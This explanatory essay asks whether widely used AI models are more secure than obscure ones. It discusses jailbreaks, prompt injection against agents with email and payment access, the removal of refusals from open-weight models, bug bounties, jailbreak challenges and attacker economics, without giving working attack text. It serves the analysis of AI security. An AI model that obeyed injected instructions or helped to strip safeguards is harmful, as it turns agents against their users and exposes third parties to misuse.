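# Whether widely used AI models are more secure than obscure ones

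## What popularity and security mean for an AI model

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to answer questions, write computer code and, increasingly, carry out tasks for people. Millions of AI models exist, but a small number of them account for most use. People used to ask whether popular operating systems and web browsers were more secure than obscure ones, and the same question now applies to AI models. Some argue that heavy use makes a model more secure because more people look for and report its flaws, and there is more money to fix them. Others argue that heavy use also attracts more attackers, and that a flaw in a model with a billion users can affect all of them.

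Part of the disagreement arises because "popular" and "secure" each cover several quantities, and a model that ranks high on one often ranks low on another. People attack some models so often that even one that is very hard to break can be involved in a great deal of damage, while a weak model may never hurt anyone because nobody bothers to attack it.

### Measures of adoption

Adoption, or popularity, is how widely people use a model. News reports measure it by number of users. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has more than 1.2 billion a week, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026. Customers and weekly users are different units, so the thirtyfold gap is only rough. But Anthropic ranks higher by revenue, with $17 billion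 in its last quarter against about $10 billion for OpenAI.

A second measure is traffic through an API, the connection one program uses to send requests to another. Most companies that build a product on someone else's model reach it through an API. This traffic is usually counted in requests or in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to models from many companies, publishes counts of its own traffic. In the week beginning 19 October 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek had 26.5% of the text requests on OpenRouter, OpenAI 18.5%, Anthropic 5.5%, and Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, 4.7%.

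According to OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), the counts exclude traffic that developers send directly to a provider's own API. They therefore do not show that DeepSeek is busier than OpenAI. The excluded traffic is large. The investment firm a16z put OpenRouter's traffic in autumn 2025 at a little over 1 trillion tokens a day, when OpenAI's API alone averaged about 8.6 trillion. OpenAI later reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or over 21 trillion a day.

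Traffic also moves quickly from one version to the next. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, ranked first in OpenRouter's table in mid-September 2026. By late October it had dropped out of the top ten, and GPT-6 Luna had entered it. Someone who trusts a model because many people have tested it may be relying on tests of the previous version.

The standard measure of popularity for models that anyone can download is the number of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for distributing them. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models in roughly the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, claimed 3 billion. Google's models had 418 million downloads and Meta's had 227 million, according to Fortune (2026).

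A download is a looser thing than it sounds. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, define it as any request to the server that holds the model's files. An automated test that fetches the same small model every hour therefore adds to the total every hour. A company that copies a model once and then serves a million customers from its own machines adds one. Lambert and Brand nonetheless find that downloads correlate strongly with the other usage data they could get. That seems right for the broad trends, but it fails badly for some families. Meta's Llama models had 476 million cumulative downloads by March 2026, about half of Qwen's total. Their share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter had meanwhile gone from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. (The zero is not literal, since the data cover only the ten busiest open models each month.)

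The last measure is the number of products that depend on a model. The closest public proxy is the number of derivatives, which are models that other people have made by altering a published one. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face, gives 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models. This count does not include products built on ChatGPT's underlying models.

A model's fame is a poor guide to how widely it is used. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) compares the year's 25 most downloaded models with the 25 that got the most "likes" from Hugging Face users, and finds only one model on both lists. A small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts text into numbers so that software can search it, had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, yet few people outside the field have heard of it. If researchers choose which models to examine by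 reputation, a model like this gets much less scrutiny than its use would suggest.

### Kinds of attack

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do what its defender forbids. In ordinary software it is usually a mistake that a programmer can find in the code and correct. The flaws peculiar to language models are tendencies in how the model responds to text, and there is seldom a single line to fix. (The software around a model has vulnerabilities of the ordinary kind as well.)

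One way to exploit such a tendency is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer has trained or set it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. Testers' criteria differ. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, applies the term to attacks that work across a range of malicious requests, without a fixed percentage. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* records at least one universal jailbreak for every system the institute had tested.

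In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's interests. What the attacker can gain depends on what the user has let the model do. According to Mediasat, for example, OpenAI's "dots" are agents that monitor a subscriber's email and calendar, sign in to websites with stored passwords and pay for purchases once the user confirms. An attacker who took control of such an agent could do far more than one who only got a chatbot to produce rude text.

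A model's popularity matters more to attackers who use prompt injection than to those who use jailbreaks. A user who wants forbidden help can try one model after another until one complies, as FAR.AI expects a determined attacker to do. He cares whether a model is capable and poorly defended, and has little reason to care how many other people use it. An outsider who wants to steal from a model's users has to attack the model they use, so the number of users matters a great deal to him, and the argument that attackers choose targets by market share applies mainly to his kind of attack. Jailbreaks mostly endanger third parties, who may never have used the model, whereas prompt injection endangers the users themselves. Someone choosing an assistant for an office should therefore worry mainly about injection, and a government worried about weapons mainly about jailbreaks.

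### How hard a model is to break

The most common measure of security is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or targeted requests on which an attack succeeds. The two versions can give very different numbers for the same model. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working. The rate per attempt is 1%, but an attacker who tries the same request 100 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. A tester who gives every request 100 tries would therefore report a rate per request of about 63%.

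Other testers measure how much effort an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one and more than 7 hours in the other. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker with its tools could find a universal jailbreak in xAI's Grok 4.5 for $58. It found none in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that the same kind of search would cost more than $14,000.

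All these figures depend on which attacks the testers tried. FAR.AI acknowledges that a skilled attacker would do better than its low-effort one, and that for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Finding a jailbreak may cost the first attacker $14,000, but everyone he shares it with can use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

### From hardness to harm

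How hard a model is to break, how often people attack it and how much damage a break does fit together in a simple formula:

**expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success**

Suppose outsiders use prompt injection to attack two AI assistants, one popular and one obscure. The popular one is twenty times harder to break per attempt, but it attracts a hundred times as many attempts.

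| | Popular model | Obscure model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a year | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 2% |
| Successful attacks | 1,000 | 200 |
| Harm per success | $500 | $500 |
| Expected harm in a year | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Users | 100 million | 1 million |
| Expected harm per user | half a cent | 10 cents |

Each user of the popular model is twenty times safer than each user of the obscure one, because the popular model is better defended and attempts on it have grown only in proportion to its users. Its users still lose five times as much in total, so it would look less secure to anyone who only counted incidents. For the two models to be equally risky for each user, the popular one would have to attract 20 million attempts, twenty times as many per user as the obscure one. Whether attackers concentrate on popular systems that heavily is an empirical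 question.

The formula is only a simple way to account for harm, and it treats its three terms as separate even though they affect one another. A published jailbreak raises the chance of success for every later attempt, while a failed attack may show the defender what to repair. Harm per success also varies, and it can jump when many products share the same flaw. The last row of the table makes little sense for jailbreaks, because the victims need not be users. An average is also of very little use for harms such as a biological weapon, where one success could outweigh thousands of petty thefts.

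### Who can repair a model

A hosted model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can watch for attacks, ban accounts, add filters and replace the model. A fix reaches every user of the service at once.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download, run and alter. Its developer can publish a better version but cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that developers cannot patch jailbreaks in such models because they no longer host the weights. It adds that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that whoever runs the model can switch off any extra monitoring.

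An open-weight model therefore has very little protection against a user who wants forbidden help, however many people have examined it. Prompt injection instead endangers the person who runs the model, who has good reason to keep its defences on and install a better version when one appears. But each operator has to do this separately, and some never will.

Many models are both open-weight and hosted. A company can download one, run it on its own servers and sell access, with whatever filters it likes. It can protect its own customers this way, but not people who run the same weights elsewhere. A fair comparison of a popular model with an obscure one therefore has to hold the form of release constant, or it may attribute the effects of hosting to popularity.

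### Obscurity and secrecy

A model is obscure when few people use or study it, and secret when its makers hide how it works. Models are often one without being the other. The models inside ChatGPT are far from obscure, but OpenAI keeps the weights of its flagship models secret. Hugging Face hosts many models that anyone can download but hardly anyone has. theCUBE Research reports that about 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while Hugging Face (2026) had earlier put the share at about half. Even the lower figure means that roughly a million public models are nearly unused.

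The classic rule about secrecy comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns its whole design. Only the key should need to be secret. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* attributes a shorter version to the mathematician Claude Shannon: "The enemy knows the system."

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a designer should not rely on keeping the design secret. Whether a cipher meets this standard doesn't depend on how many people have heard of it, so the principle doesn't favour popular systems, although people sometimes cite it as though it did. The claim that wide use leads to better defences is separate and needs its own evidence.

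Obscurity may also hide less than it seems to, because many little-used models on Hugging Face are altered copies of Qwen or Llama. An attacker who has never heard of a particular copy may already know the original well.

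## The argument that wide use makes a model more secure

The belief that a crowd of users makes software better comes from the free software movement of the 1990s. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), the programmer Eric Raymond argued that Linux, an operating system that volunteers wrote together over the internet, had so few bugs because so many people looked at its code. He wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," and called this Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux.

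### Linus's law and its first critics

Raymond gave a longer and more careful version of the slogan in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*. With enough testers and co-developers, he argued, somebody will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to somebody. Torvalds told him that these are often two different people, and that finding the problem is the harder part. More users help because each one uses the program a little differently and so tests a different part of it. They can also work in parallel, since they have to talk to the maintainer but hardly at all to one another.

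Raymond was writing about bugs in general. People annoyed by an ordinary bug have a reason to complain, but a security flaw may annoy nobody until an attacker finds it, and the attacker has a strong reason to keep quiet. Supporters of open-source software, whose code anyone may read, still applied the law to security. In a paper for the Linux company Red Hat, the security firm TruSecure wrote that a system will be "more secure when you can inspect the code".

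A writer on Microsoft's security blog quoted that line in 2006 and replied that people who can inspect code don't necessarily do it. He added that Raymond had asked only for many users who report problems and enough developers to fix them, without requiring anyone to read the code, and that Microsoft had both the users and the developers. Millions of people used Windows, their machines could send crash reports to the company, and more than a million people had tried one major update before its release.

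Microsoft's version of the argument is the one that applies to AI. Even when a developer publishes a model's weights, hardly anyone can interpret them, so people mostly find flaws in a model by using it.

The security researcher John Viega had made a more damaging objection in 2000. In Datamation's *The Myth of Open Source Security*, he admitted that Mailman, a mailing-list program he had written, had contained several glaring security holes for three years. Anyone with a text-search tool and a little knowledge of security could have found them in seconds. People had installed the program thousands of times, but nobody reported the holes, apparently because each user assumed that somebody else had checked the code. Viega concluded that having many eyes on software does more to convince people it is secure than to make it secure.

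Part of his explanation was that programmers look at the code they want to change, and few of them know what a security flaw looks like. But experts also miss flaws. Hackers and auditors examined wu-ftpd, a file-transfer program with fewer than 8,000 lines of code, many times, yet several serious flaws stayed in it for years.

Viega still thought that programs with a small audience were "particularly at risk", because fewer people look at them. He and Raymond therefore agreed that a larger audience helps but disagreed about how much, which anecdotes can't settle. Automated scrutiny also seems to favor popular programs. Anthropic (2026) uses Claude to search for vulnerabilities in "widely used" open-source software, so an obscure program may go unsearched for a long time.

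Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, went undetected for two years even though millions of servers ran the software. In *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, on the blog Coding Horror, the programmer Jeff Atwood noted that far fewer people review a program than use it. He argued that companies have to pay experts to review code. If he is right, popularity makes software more secure mainly by bringing in the money for that review.

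Red Hat's chief technology officer, Chris Wright, has since applied the Linux argument to AI almost unchanged. Writing for the company, he predicts that open models and the open software around them will be "the most secure foundation for the future of computing". He expects broad scrutiny to expose flaws that would stay hidden in a closed model. But his argument is about openness, and it gives little reason to think an open model is secure if hardly anyone has downloaded it.

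### From use to hardening

The argument that wide use makes an AI model more secure depends on a series of steps, any of which can fail. More use must bring more attempts to break the model, and the developer must notice some of these attempts and use what it learns to improve the model's defences. Revenue from users can then pay for further testing, and the fear of losing those users gives the developer a reason to do this work.

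Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is an attempted attack. A model that handles 100 million conversations a day then faces 1,000 attempts a day, while a model that handles 10,000 faces one every ten days. The extra attempts help the developer secure the model only if they differ from one another. If 990 of the 1,000 are the same jailbreak copied from a forum, the developer learns about at most eleven different attacks.

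The developer also has to notice the attacks. Microsoft could collect crash reports automatically because a computer can detect when a program has crashed. A successful jailbreak produces a fluent answer, so it may look like any other conversation in the developer's logs. To catch it, the developer needs a monitor that detects harmful answers or a person who reports what happened. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer doesn't have the logs.

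Reports of flaws can be hard to verify. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes staff failing to reproduce reported flaws despite having a clear explanation and a video. A model can answer the same input differently each time, so staff can't tell a mistaken report from a real flaw that appears once in a hundred tries.

A popular product can also attract many useless reports. According to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026), Google cut its standard rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser because AI tools had made it easy to write detailed reports of little value. More reports make a model safer only if the developer has enough skilled people to sort them.

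Once the developer understands an attack, it can train the model to refuse similar requests or build a filter that blocks them. It can also keep the attack as a regression test and run it on every new version to check that the flaw hasn't come back. Users' complaints can help with this work. *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reports that Google wants people to flag bad content through the feedback tools in its products, so that its teams can use the reports in safety training.

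Such repairs make a model more secure over time only if each one stops more than the exact attack that prompted it and carries over to the next version. Google doubts the first condition, warning that any particular model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks and that preventing them all may be infeasible. Raymond could assume that a program has a limited number of bugs and that every repair leaves fewer. If jailbreaks never run out, repairs help only when they remove a whole family of attacks or make the remaining ones harder to find.

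The best-documented example of hardening is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters built to block dangerous scientific information. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past the prototype. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025, Anthropic challenged outsiders to break a demonstration version. HackerOne, which ran the challenge, reports in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak.

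This is impressive, but it isn't very good evidence that *use* hardens a model. Anthropic trained the filters on synthetic examples, which it generated from written rules about what Claude may and may not help with. It recruited the attackers by offering them money. A developer with few customers could have done both if it had the money and staff.

The argument also assumes that wide use brings in revenue and that the developer spends it on security. Downloads of a free model bring in no revenue directly, and Anthropic earns more than OpenAI with far fewer users. A developer could also spend its revenue on making the model more capable instead of on red teams, the people it employs to attack its own systems. The developer of a little-used model, meanwhile, can have rich investors.

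A developer might spend more on defence to protect its reputation. Anthropic makes this connection in the rules of its public bounty, where it says outside researchers help it improve security "as our products reach a wider audience". A company with many customers has more to lose from a public failure if those customers hear about it and can go elsewhere. This pressure should be stronger for prompt injection, where the customers are the victims, than for jailbreaks. But it doesn't guarantee a quick repair. Viega's team took many months to fix the holes in Mailman after he identified them, because security wasn't its most urgent concern.

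### What AI developers pay for

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Because it is open to people who have no other reason to help, it is the closest a company can come to paying for the large group of testers Raymond described.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems in its products (OpenAI, 2026). It covers prompt injections that take over a user's agent or leak the user's data, leaks of OpenAI's own secrets, and ways around its account restrictions. The top payment is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. A prompt injection must work at least half the time to qualify. This makes reports easier to check, but it excludes less reliable attacks that could still affect many of OpenAI's users. An injection that works 10% of the time would not qualify, yet an attacker who got it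 in front of a million users' agents could expect to take over 100,000 of them.

Jailbreaks are outside this programme. OpenAI handles some of them in private contests. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five questions about biological dangers. OpenAI vetted the entrants and required them to keep all their findings secret.

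Anthropic divides the work in a similar way. In May it moved its older programme for reporting vulnerabilities into a public bounty, which pays for flaws in the company's infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays for jailbreaks, with up to $35,000 for a new universal one that yields detailed biological information. Researchers have to apply, and those Anthropic accepts get free access to a copy of its latest defended model. Anthropic may use their submissions to develop its models, so this programme at least provides a direct route from a reported attack to a possible repair.

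Anthropic's top reward for finding a universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 a year later, in the contest described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The increase could reflect a growing company buying more scrutiny. It could also mean that universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, so researchers wanted more money for the effort.

In the first year of Google's rewards for AI flaws, which began in October 2023, the company received over 140 reports, acted on about one in six and paid out more than $50,000. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* records that an invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 drew more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000 in rewards. That one event drew about half as many reports as the public programme had in a year, for roughly eight times the money. Google had a huge number of users in both periods,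 so the difference presumably came from who was looking and how much they could earn.

In October 2025 Google launched a separate bug bounty programme for AI, which pays up to $20,000 for a single flaw, or $30,000 with bonuses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Only flaws in the highest tier of products earn the top rate, which steers researchers towards those products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that jailbreaks remain excluded. Google had earlier explained that a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the user who tries it, and that it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same.

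An ordinary user who finds a jailbreak by chance therefore can't collect a public bounty from any of the three companies, although Anthropic gives an email address for such reports. The companies mostly pay specialists to look for flaws, and much of what those specialists find stays private. Participants in Anthropic's program may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it, so outsiders can't easily check how many reports led to fixes. Google, by contrast, says "we buy bugs, not silence", though it asks researchers to give it time to fix a flaw before they publish it.

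Nobody seems to have surveyed how many smaller AI developers offer bounties. Atwood's experience with Discourse, the free forum software he co-founded, suggests the problem they face. He gave stickers and T-shirts to people who reported flaws. He argued that if every major company pays for reports, the best researchers will look for flaws in those companies' products, and a project without a big budget will struggle to get their attention.

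A small developer can build its product on a large company's hosted model and benefit from that company's filters. It can also attack its own model, and FAR.AI's $58 estimate for Grok 4.5 suggests that this needn't cost much. But it can't easily learn from the attacks that larger companies have paid to discover and then kept secret. Red Hat, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the Linux Foundation and others have proposed an exchange that would collect and share findings about AI failures confidentially. If it worked, obscure models would benefit from the attacks on popular ones, and the advantage of being popular would shrink.

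### What the argument predicts

Bounties and filters could make popular models more secure even if use itself contributes nothing, because popular models tend to have rich developers, who can pay for both before they have any customers. The argument from use makes a further prediction. If two models have the same design and the same security budget, the more heavily used one should become harder to break over time. The two should start out equally secure, a gap should open as one developer sees more attacks than the other, and that gap should persist when both replace their models with new versions.

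A fair test would measure how hard a widely used model and an obscure one are to break, rather than count incidents, and it would use attacks that neither developer had seen. If the widely used model did better only against jailbreaks its own users had already tried, its developer would have a longer list of known attacks, but both models would be equally easy to break with a new one.

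## The argument that wide use makes a model a more attractive target

A popular model earns its developer more money to spend on defence, but attackers can also make more money by breaking it. An attack usually takes a lot of work to develop and very little to repeat, so it is more profitable when more people use the targeted system. If attackers choose targets by what they expect to earn, popular systems will face more attempts than obscure ones.

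### What an attack costs and what it earns

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula for what an attack is worth to a criminal who wants money:

**value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack**

They expect a program with 10,000 users to be much cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. To take invented numbers, suppose an attack earns an average of one cent per user. If an attack on the large program costs $50,000 to develop, it earns $100,000 and the attacker makes a profit of $50,000. If an attack on the small program costs $1,000, a fiftieth as much, it earns only $100 and the attacker loses $900.

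Repeating an attack, by contrast, can be almost free. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* gives the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into handing over passwords or money. Once they have the equipment, sending 10 million emails costs little more than sending 5 million.

Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that criminals who prey on ordinary internet users can only use techniques that scale in this way. An earlier Microsoft paper, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), gives an example of one that doesn't. Knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally get a thief into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth. Many technically possible attacks therefore never happen, and an obscure system can have an obvious flaw for years without harm.

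### O'Donnell's model of Mac malware

In 2008 criminals wrote very little malicious software (malware) for Apple's Mac computers. In *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, O'Donnell (2008) used game theory to predict when this would change. The journalist Andy Greenberg explained the model in an article on MacSurfer. O'Donnell assumed that no Mac runs antivirus software, that every other computer does, and that all computers are equally valuable to an attacker.

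Let *f* be the share of computers that aren't Macs, *d* the fraction of attacks that their antivirus software stops, and *v* the value of a successful attack on one computer. Attacking the other computers then earns (1 − *d*)*fv*, and attacking Macs earns (1 − *f*)*v*. Attackers turn to Macs when the two are equal:

(1 − *d*)*fv* = (1 − *f*)*v*

The value *v* cancels, which leaves *f* = 1/(2 − *d*). The share of Macs at the tipping point is 1 − *f*, or (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*).

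| Attacks that antivirus software stops | Mac share at which attackers turn to Macs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 95% | 4.8% |

O'Donnell assumed that antivirus software stopped 80% of attacks on PCs, so he predicted that Macs would become attractive targets at about one sixth of the market. If no computer had antivirus software, attackers would prefer Macs only once most computers were Macs. As the dominant system's defences improve, its smaller rival becomes worth attacking at a lower market share, so an obscure system is safe only while the popular one is fairly easy to attack.

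A writer on FutureFive New Zealand doubted the precise figure but accepted the underlying argument about money. He said the figure reminded him of the television drama *Numb3rs*, where academics bring in game theory as a plot device.

### The Flashback outbreak

In the spring of 2012, malware called Flashback infected more than 650,000 Macs, according to The Conversation. Rik Farrow (2012), in *Musings*, put the Mac's share at about 11%, so by O'Donnell's calculation Mac users should have been safe for a while longer. O'Donnell told Greenberg that the outbreak came early because antivirus software had become more effective than he had assumed. In a test that March, even the worst antivirus program detected about 93% of the malware. Greenberg put 93% into the equation and got a threshold of 6.5%, which Apple had passed years before.

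This explanation is plausible, but it would fit almost any outcome. The best program in the same test detected 99.7%, which puts the threshold at a 0.3% market share and would have made Macs attractive long before 2012. The Mac's share is uncertain too. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* gives roughly 7% worldwide and more than 10% in the United States, while Kaspersky's site Securelist gives just over 5% for 2011. The outbreak fits the model if antivirus software stopped at least 88% of attacks (for a share of 11%), 92% (for 7%) or 95% (for 5%). All three detection rates are believable, so we can't use Flashback to judge whether the equation is right.

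Better evidence supports the more general claim that Macs had been safe because criminals ignored them. Securelist notes that the 2007 "Month of Apple Bugs" project had already shown that Apple's software was full of exploitable flaws. In SecurityWeek's *Don't Panic Over Latest Mac Malware Story*, the security researcher Charlie Miller calls the Mac "safer, but less secure". He compares it to an unlocked farmhouse in the country, and Windows to a house with barred windows in a bad part of town.

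Apple's slow repairs also made Flashback worse. The malware used a flaw in Java, software that runs programs on many kinds of computer. Greenberg reports that Apple left the flaw open for 48 days after Java's owner, Oracle, released a fix. If Apple had fixed it sooner, the outbreak might have been much smaller, even with the Mac's market share unchanged.

O'Donnell admitted that his model leaves out the effort of switching to a new target. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that attackers who move to a new operating system have to learn new skills and find new tools, while Windows already had markets where they could buy what they needed. This effort protects an obscure system beyond the point where O'Donnell's equation predicts attackers will turn to it. But the protection can disappear quickly once somebody builds the tools and sells them. In 2011, a year before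 Flashback, Computerwoche reported that criminals were selling a kit for building Mac malware, which a security firm called the first of its kind.

### Which flaws attackers choose

One outbreak is weak evidence, but security companies have recorded millions of attacks on ordinary computers. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) used such records in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* to test whether development costs shape what attackers do. In their model, an attacker pays a large fixed cost for each new exploit, a working method of using a vulnerability. He therefore keeps using an old exploit until too few computers are still vulnerable to it. He also has little reason to build a second exploit for the same version of a program, since it would mostly reach computers he can already attack.

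They checked these predictions against data from the security company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. When they compared pairs of attacks on the same computer, the second usually used the same vulnerability as the first. The second attack was more likely to use a new vulnerability only when the two were more than about 800 days apart, and about 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. The one clear exception was a pair of flaws in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. The published exploit for one was practically a copy of the exploit for the other, so the second exploit took almost no work to build.

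This pattern supports the idea that attackers avoid development costs, but Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that it could also arise if only a handful of people were able to write exploits.

Exploit prices also support this argument. For *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, Allodi (2018) infiltrated a Russian criminal market, where he found exploits for software from Microsoft, Oracle and Adobe, which most computers ran. Exploits sold on their own cost about $3,000 on average, but criminals could rent a kit containing several for about $700 for three weeks. When the price of an exploit doubled, the odds that attackers used its vulnerability on a large scale roughly halved. These figures come from a single market and 38 packages of exploits, so the exact relationship may not hold elsewhere.

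Neither study measures whether each user of a popular system is at greater risk. *Hacking is not random*, by Vasek, Wadleigh and Moore, comes closer. It compares the use of content management systems (software for building and editing websites) on about 210,000 randomly chosen .com sites and on thousands of sites that criminals had hacked, mostly in 2012. Sites running WordPress, the most popular system, were more than four times as likely to have been hacked for phishing as sites running none. The risk also rose with a system's market share.

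More surprisingly, sites with out-of-date software were hacked less often than sites with current versions. Vasek and colleagues suggest that attackers concentrate on current versions because more people use them, even though the old ones have more known flaws. If that's right, the extra attacks drawn by popularity outweighed the benefit of security fixes.

Plugins offer a rival explanation. WordPress lets users install many of them, which adds flaws as well as features, and sites with more plugins were hacked more often. Vasek and colleagues think popularity and customizability both matter. Some of the sites without a content management system may also have been simple pages that offered attackers little to break into. An AI assistant that connects to many outside tools could have the same problem as a WordPress site with many plugins, regardless of how many people use the assistant.

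### Security and market share

O'Donnell treated each system's market share as fixed, but users can leave a system that keeps getting attacked. Arce (2016), in *Malware and Market Share*, models users who choose between two platforms while attackers choose which to target. Users want a popular platform because more people write software for it, but they get this benefit only if attackers don't break the platform.

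If *s* is the first platform's share, *p* the chance that an attack on it fails, and *q* the same chance for the second platform, Arce finds that the market settles where

*s*/(1 − *s*) = √[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

For example, if attacks succeed 50% of the time on the first platform and 72% on the second, the ratio is 1.44 and its square root is 1.2, so the safer platform gets about 55% of the users. Because of the square root, a platform needs a disproportionately large improvement in security to gain a given advantage in users. When it does improve, attackers target it more because it now has more users.

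The feedback makes sense, but the formula can't describe a market with a dominant leader. It holds only if users prefer the second platform whenever attackers target the first. This requires the square of the first platform's relative share to be less than 1/*p*, and the formula already keeps that square below 1/(1 − *p*). At least one of these limits is always 2 or less, so no platform can have more than about 59% of the market. Arce puts Windows at 91% of personal computers. People evidently choose a computer for many reasons besides malware, and the same is presumably true of AI models.

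Arce also describes a model by Garcia, Sun and Shen in which the smaller platform competes by offering better security at a lower price. A small AI developer could do the same, which would make its AI model both obscure and hard to break.

### Two AI assistants

Prompt injection fits O'Donnell's model fairly well, because the attacker wants to reach as many of an assistant's users as possible. In an invented example, assistant A has 90% of users and assistant B has 10%. An attack that reaches a user succeeds 1% of the time against A and 5% against B. An attacker can reach a million people, split between the assistants by share, but has time to build an attack for only one assistant.

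| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Users reached | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Success rate | 1% | 5% |
| Victims | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Victims if A halves its success rate | 4,500 | 5,000 |

At first the attacker targets A, so B's users are safe even though B is five times easier to break. Then A's developer improves its defences, and the success rate of attacks on A falls to 0.5%. That makes B the better target, so the attacker switches to it. B's users now have a 5% chance of becoming victims when an attack reaches them, although B has not changed.

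In general, B becomes the better target when its share exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the success rates against A and B. With rates of 1% and 5%, the threshold is one sixth, the same as O'Donnell's, because A is again five times as hard to attack as B. With rates of 0.5% and 5%, the threshold is 9.1%.

Real attackers wouldn't all switch at once. If many of them go after A's users, they compete for the same victims, and some will do better by attacking B earlier. They also may not have to choose between A and B. A Windows malware author had to learn a good deal before attacking a Mac, but both assistants read ordinary language, so adapting an attack from one to the other is probably easier. Sometimes the same attack works on both without changes, which exposes B's users to attacks built for A.

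Victims also vary in value more than O'Donnell assumed. He told Computerwoche that his model might not work for phones, because a hacked phone and a hacked computer aren't worth the same. An assistant that can make payments is worth more to a thief than one that only answers questions. If each of B's victims were worth twice as much as each of A's, B would be the better target from the start, even with only 10% of the users.

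An attacker's opportunity also depends on how quickly the developer repairs a flaw. In the model by Allodi and colleagues, the number of vulnerable systems falls over time as *Nθe*^(−*λt*), where *N* is the number of systems, *θ* the fraction that have the flaw and *λ* the rate of repair. Added up over time, this comes to *Nθ*/*λ*, so halving the average time a flaw stays open reduces the opportunity as much as halving the number of users. Suppose a hosted model has 100 million users and its provider fixes a flaw after one day on average, which gives attackers 100 million user-days. An open-weight model with 5 million users, whose operators take 30 days on average to install a fix, gives them 150 million. The less popular model is the better target here, if attackers can reach its users as easily.

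### Why jailbreaks are different

O'Donnell's model fits jailbreaks poorly, because someone who wants forbidden help gains nothing from a model's other users.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* distinguishes two situations. In the first, an attacker goes after a whole population, so he faces the combined effort of everyone in it and his profit depends on the average target. In the second, security is only as good as that of the least secure target. Large-scale prompt injection is mostly like the first, while jailbreaking is like the second, because someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one capable model to comply.

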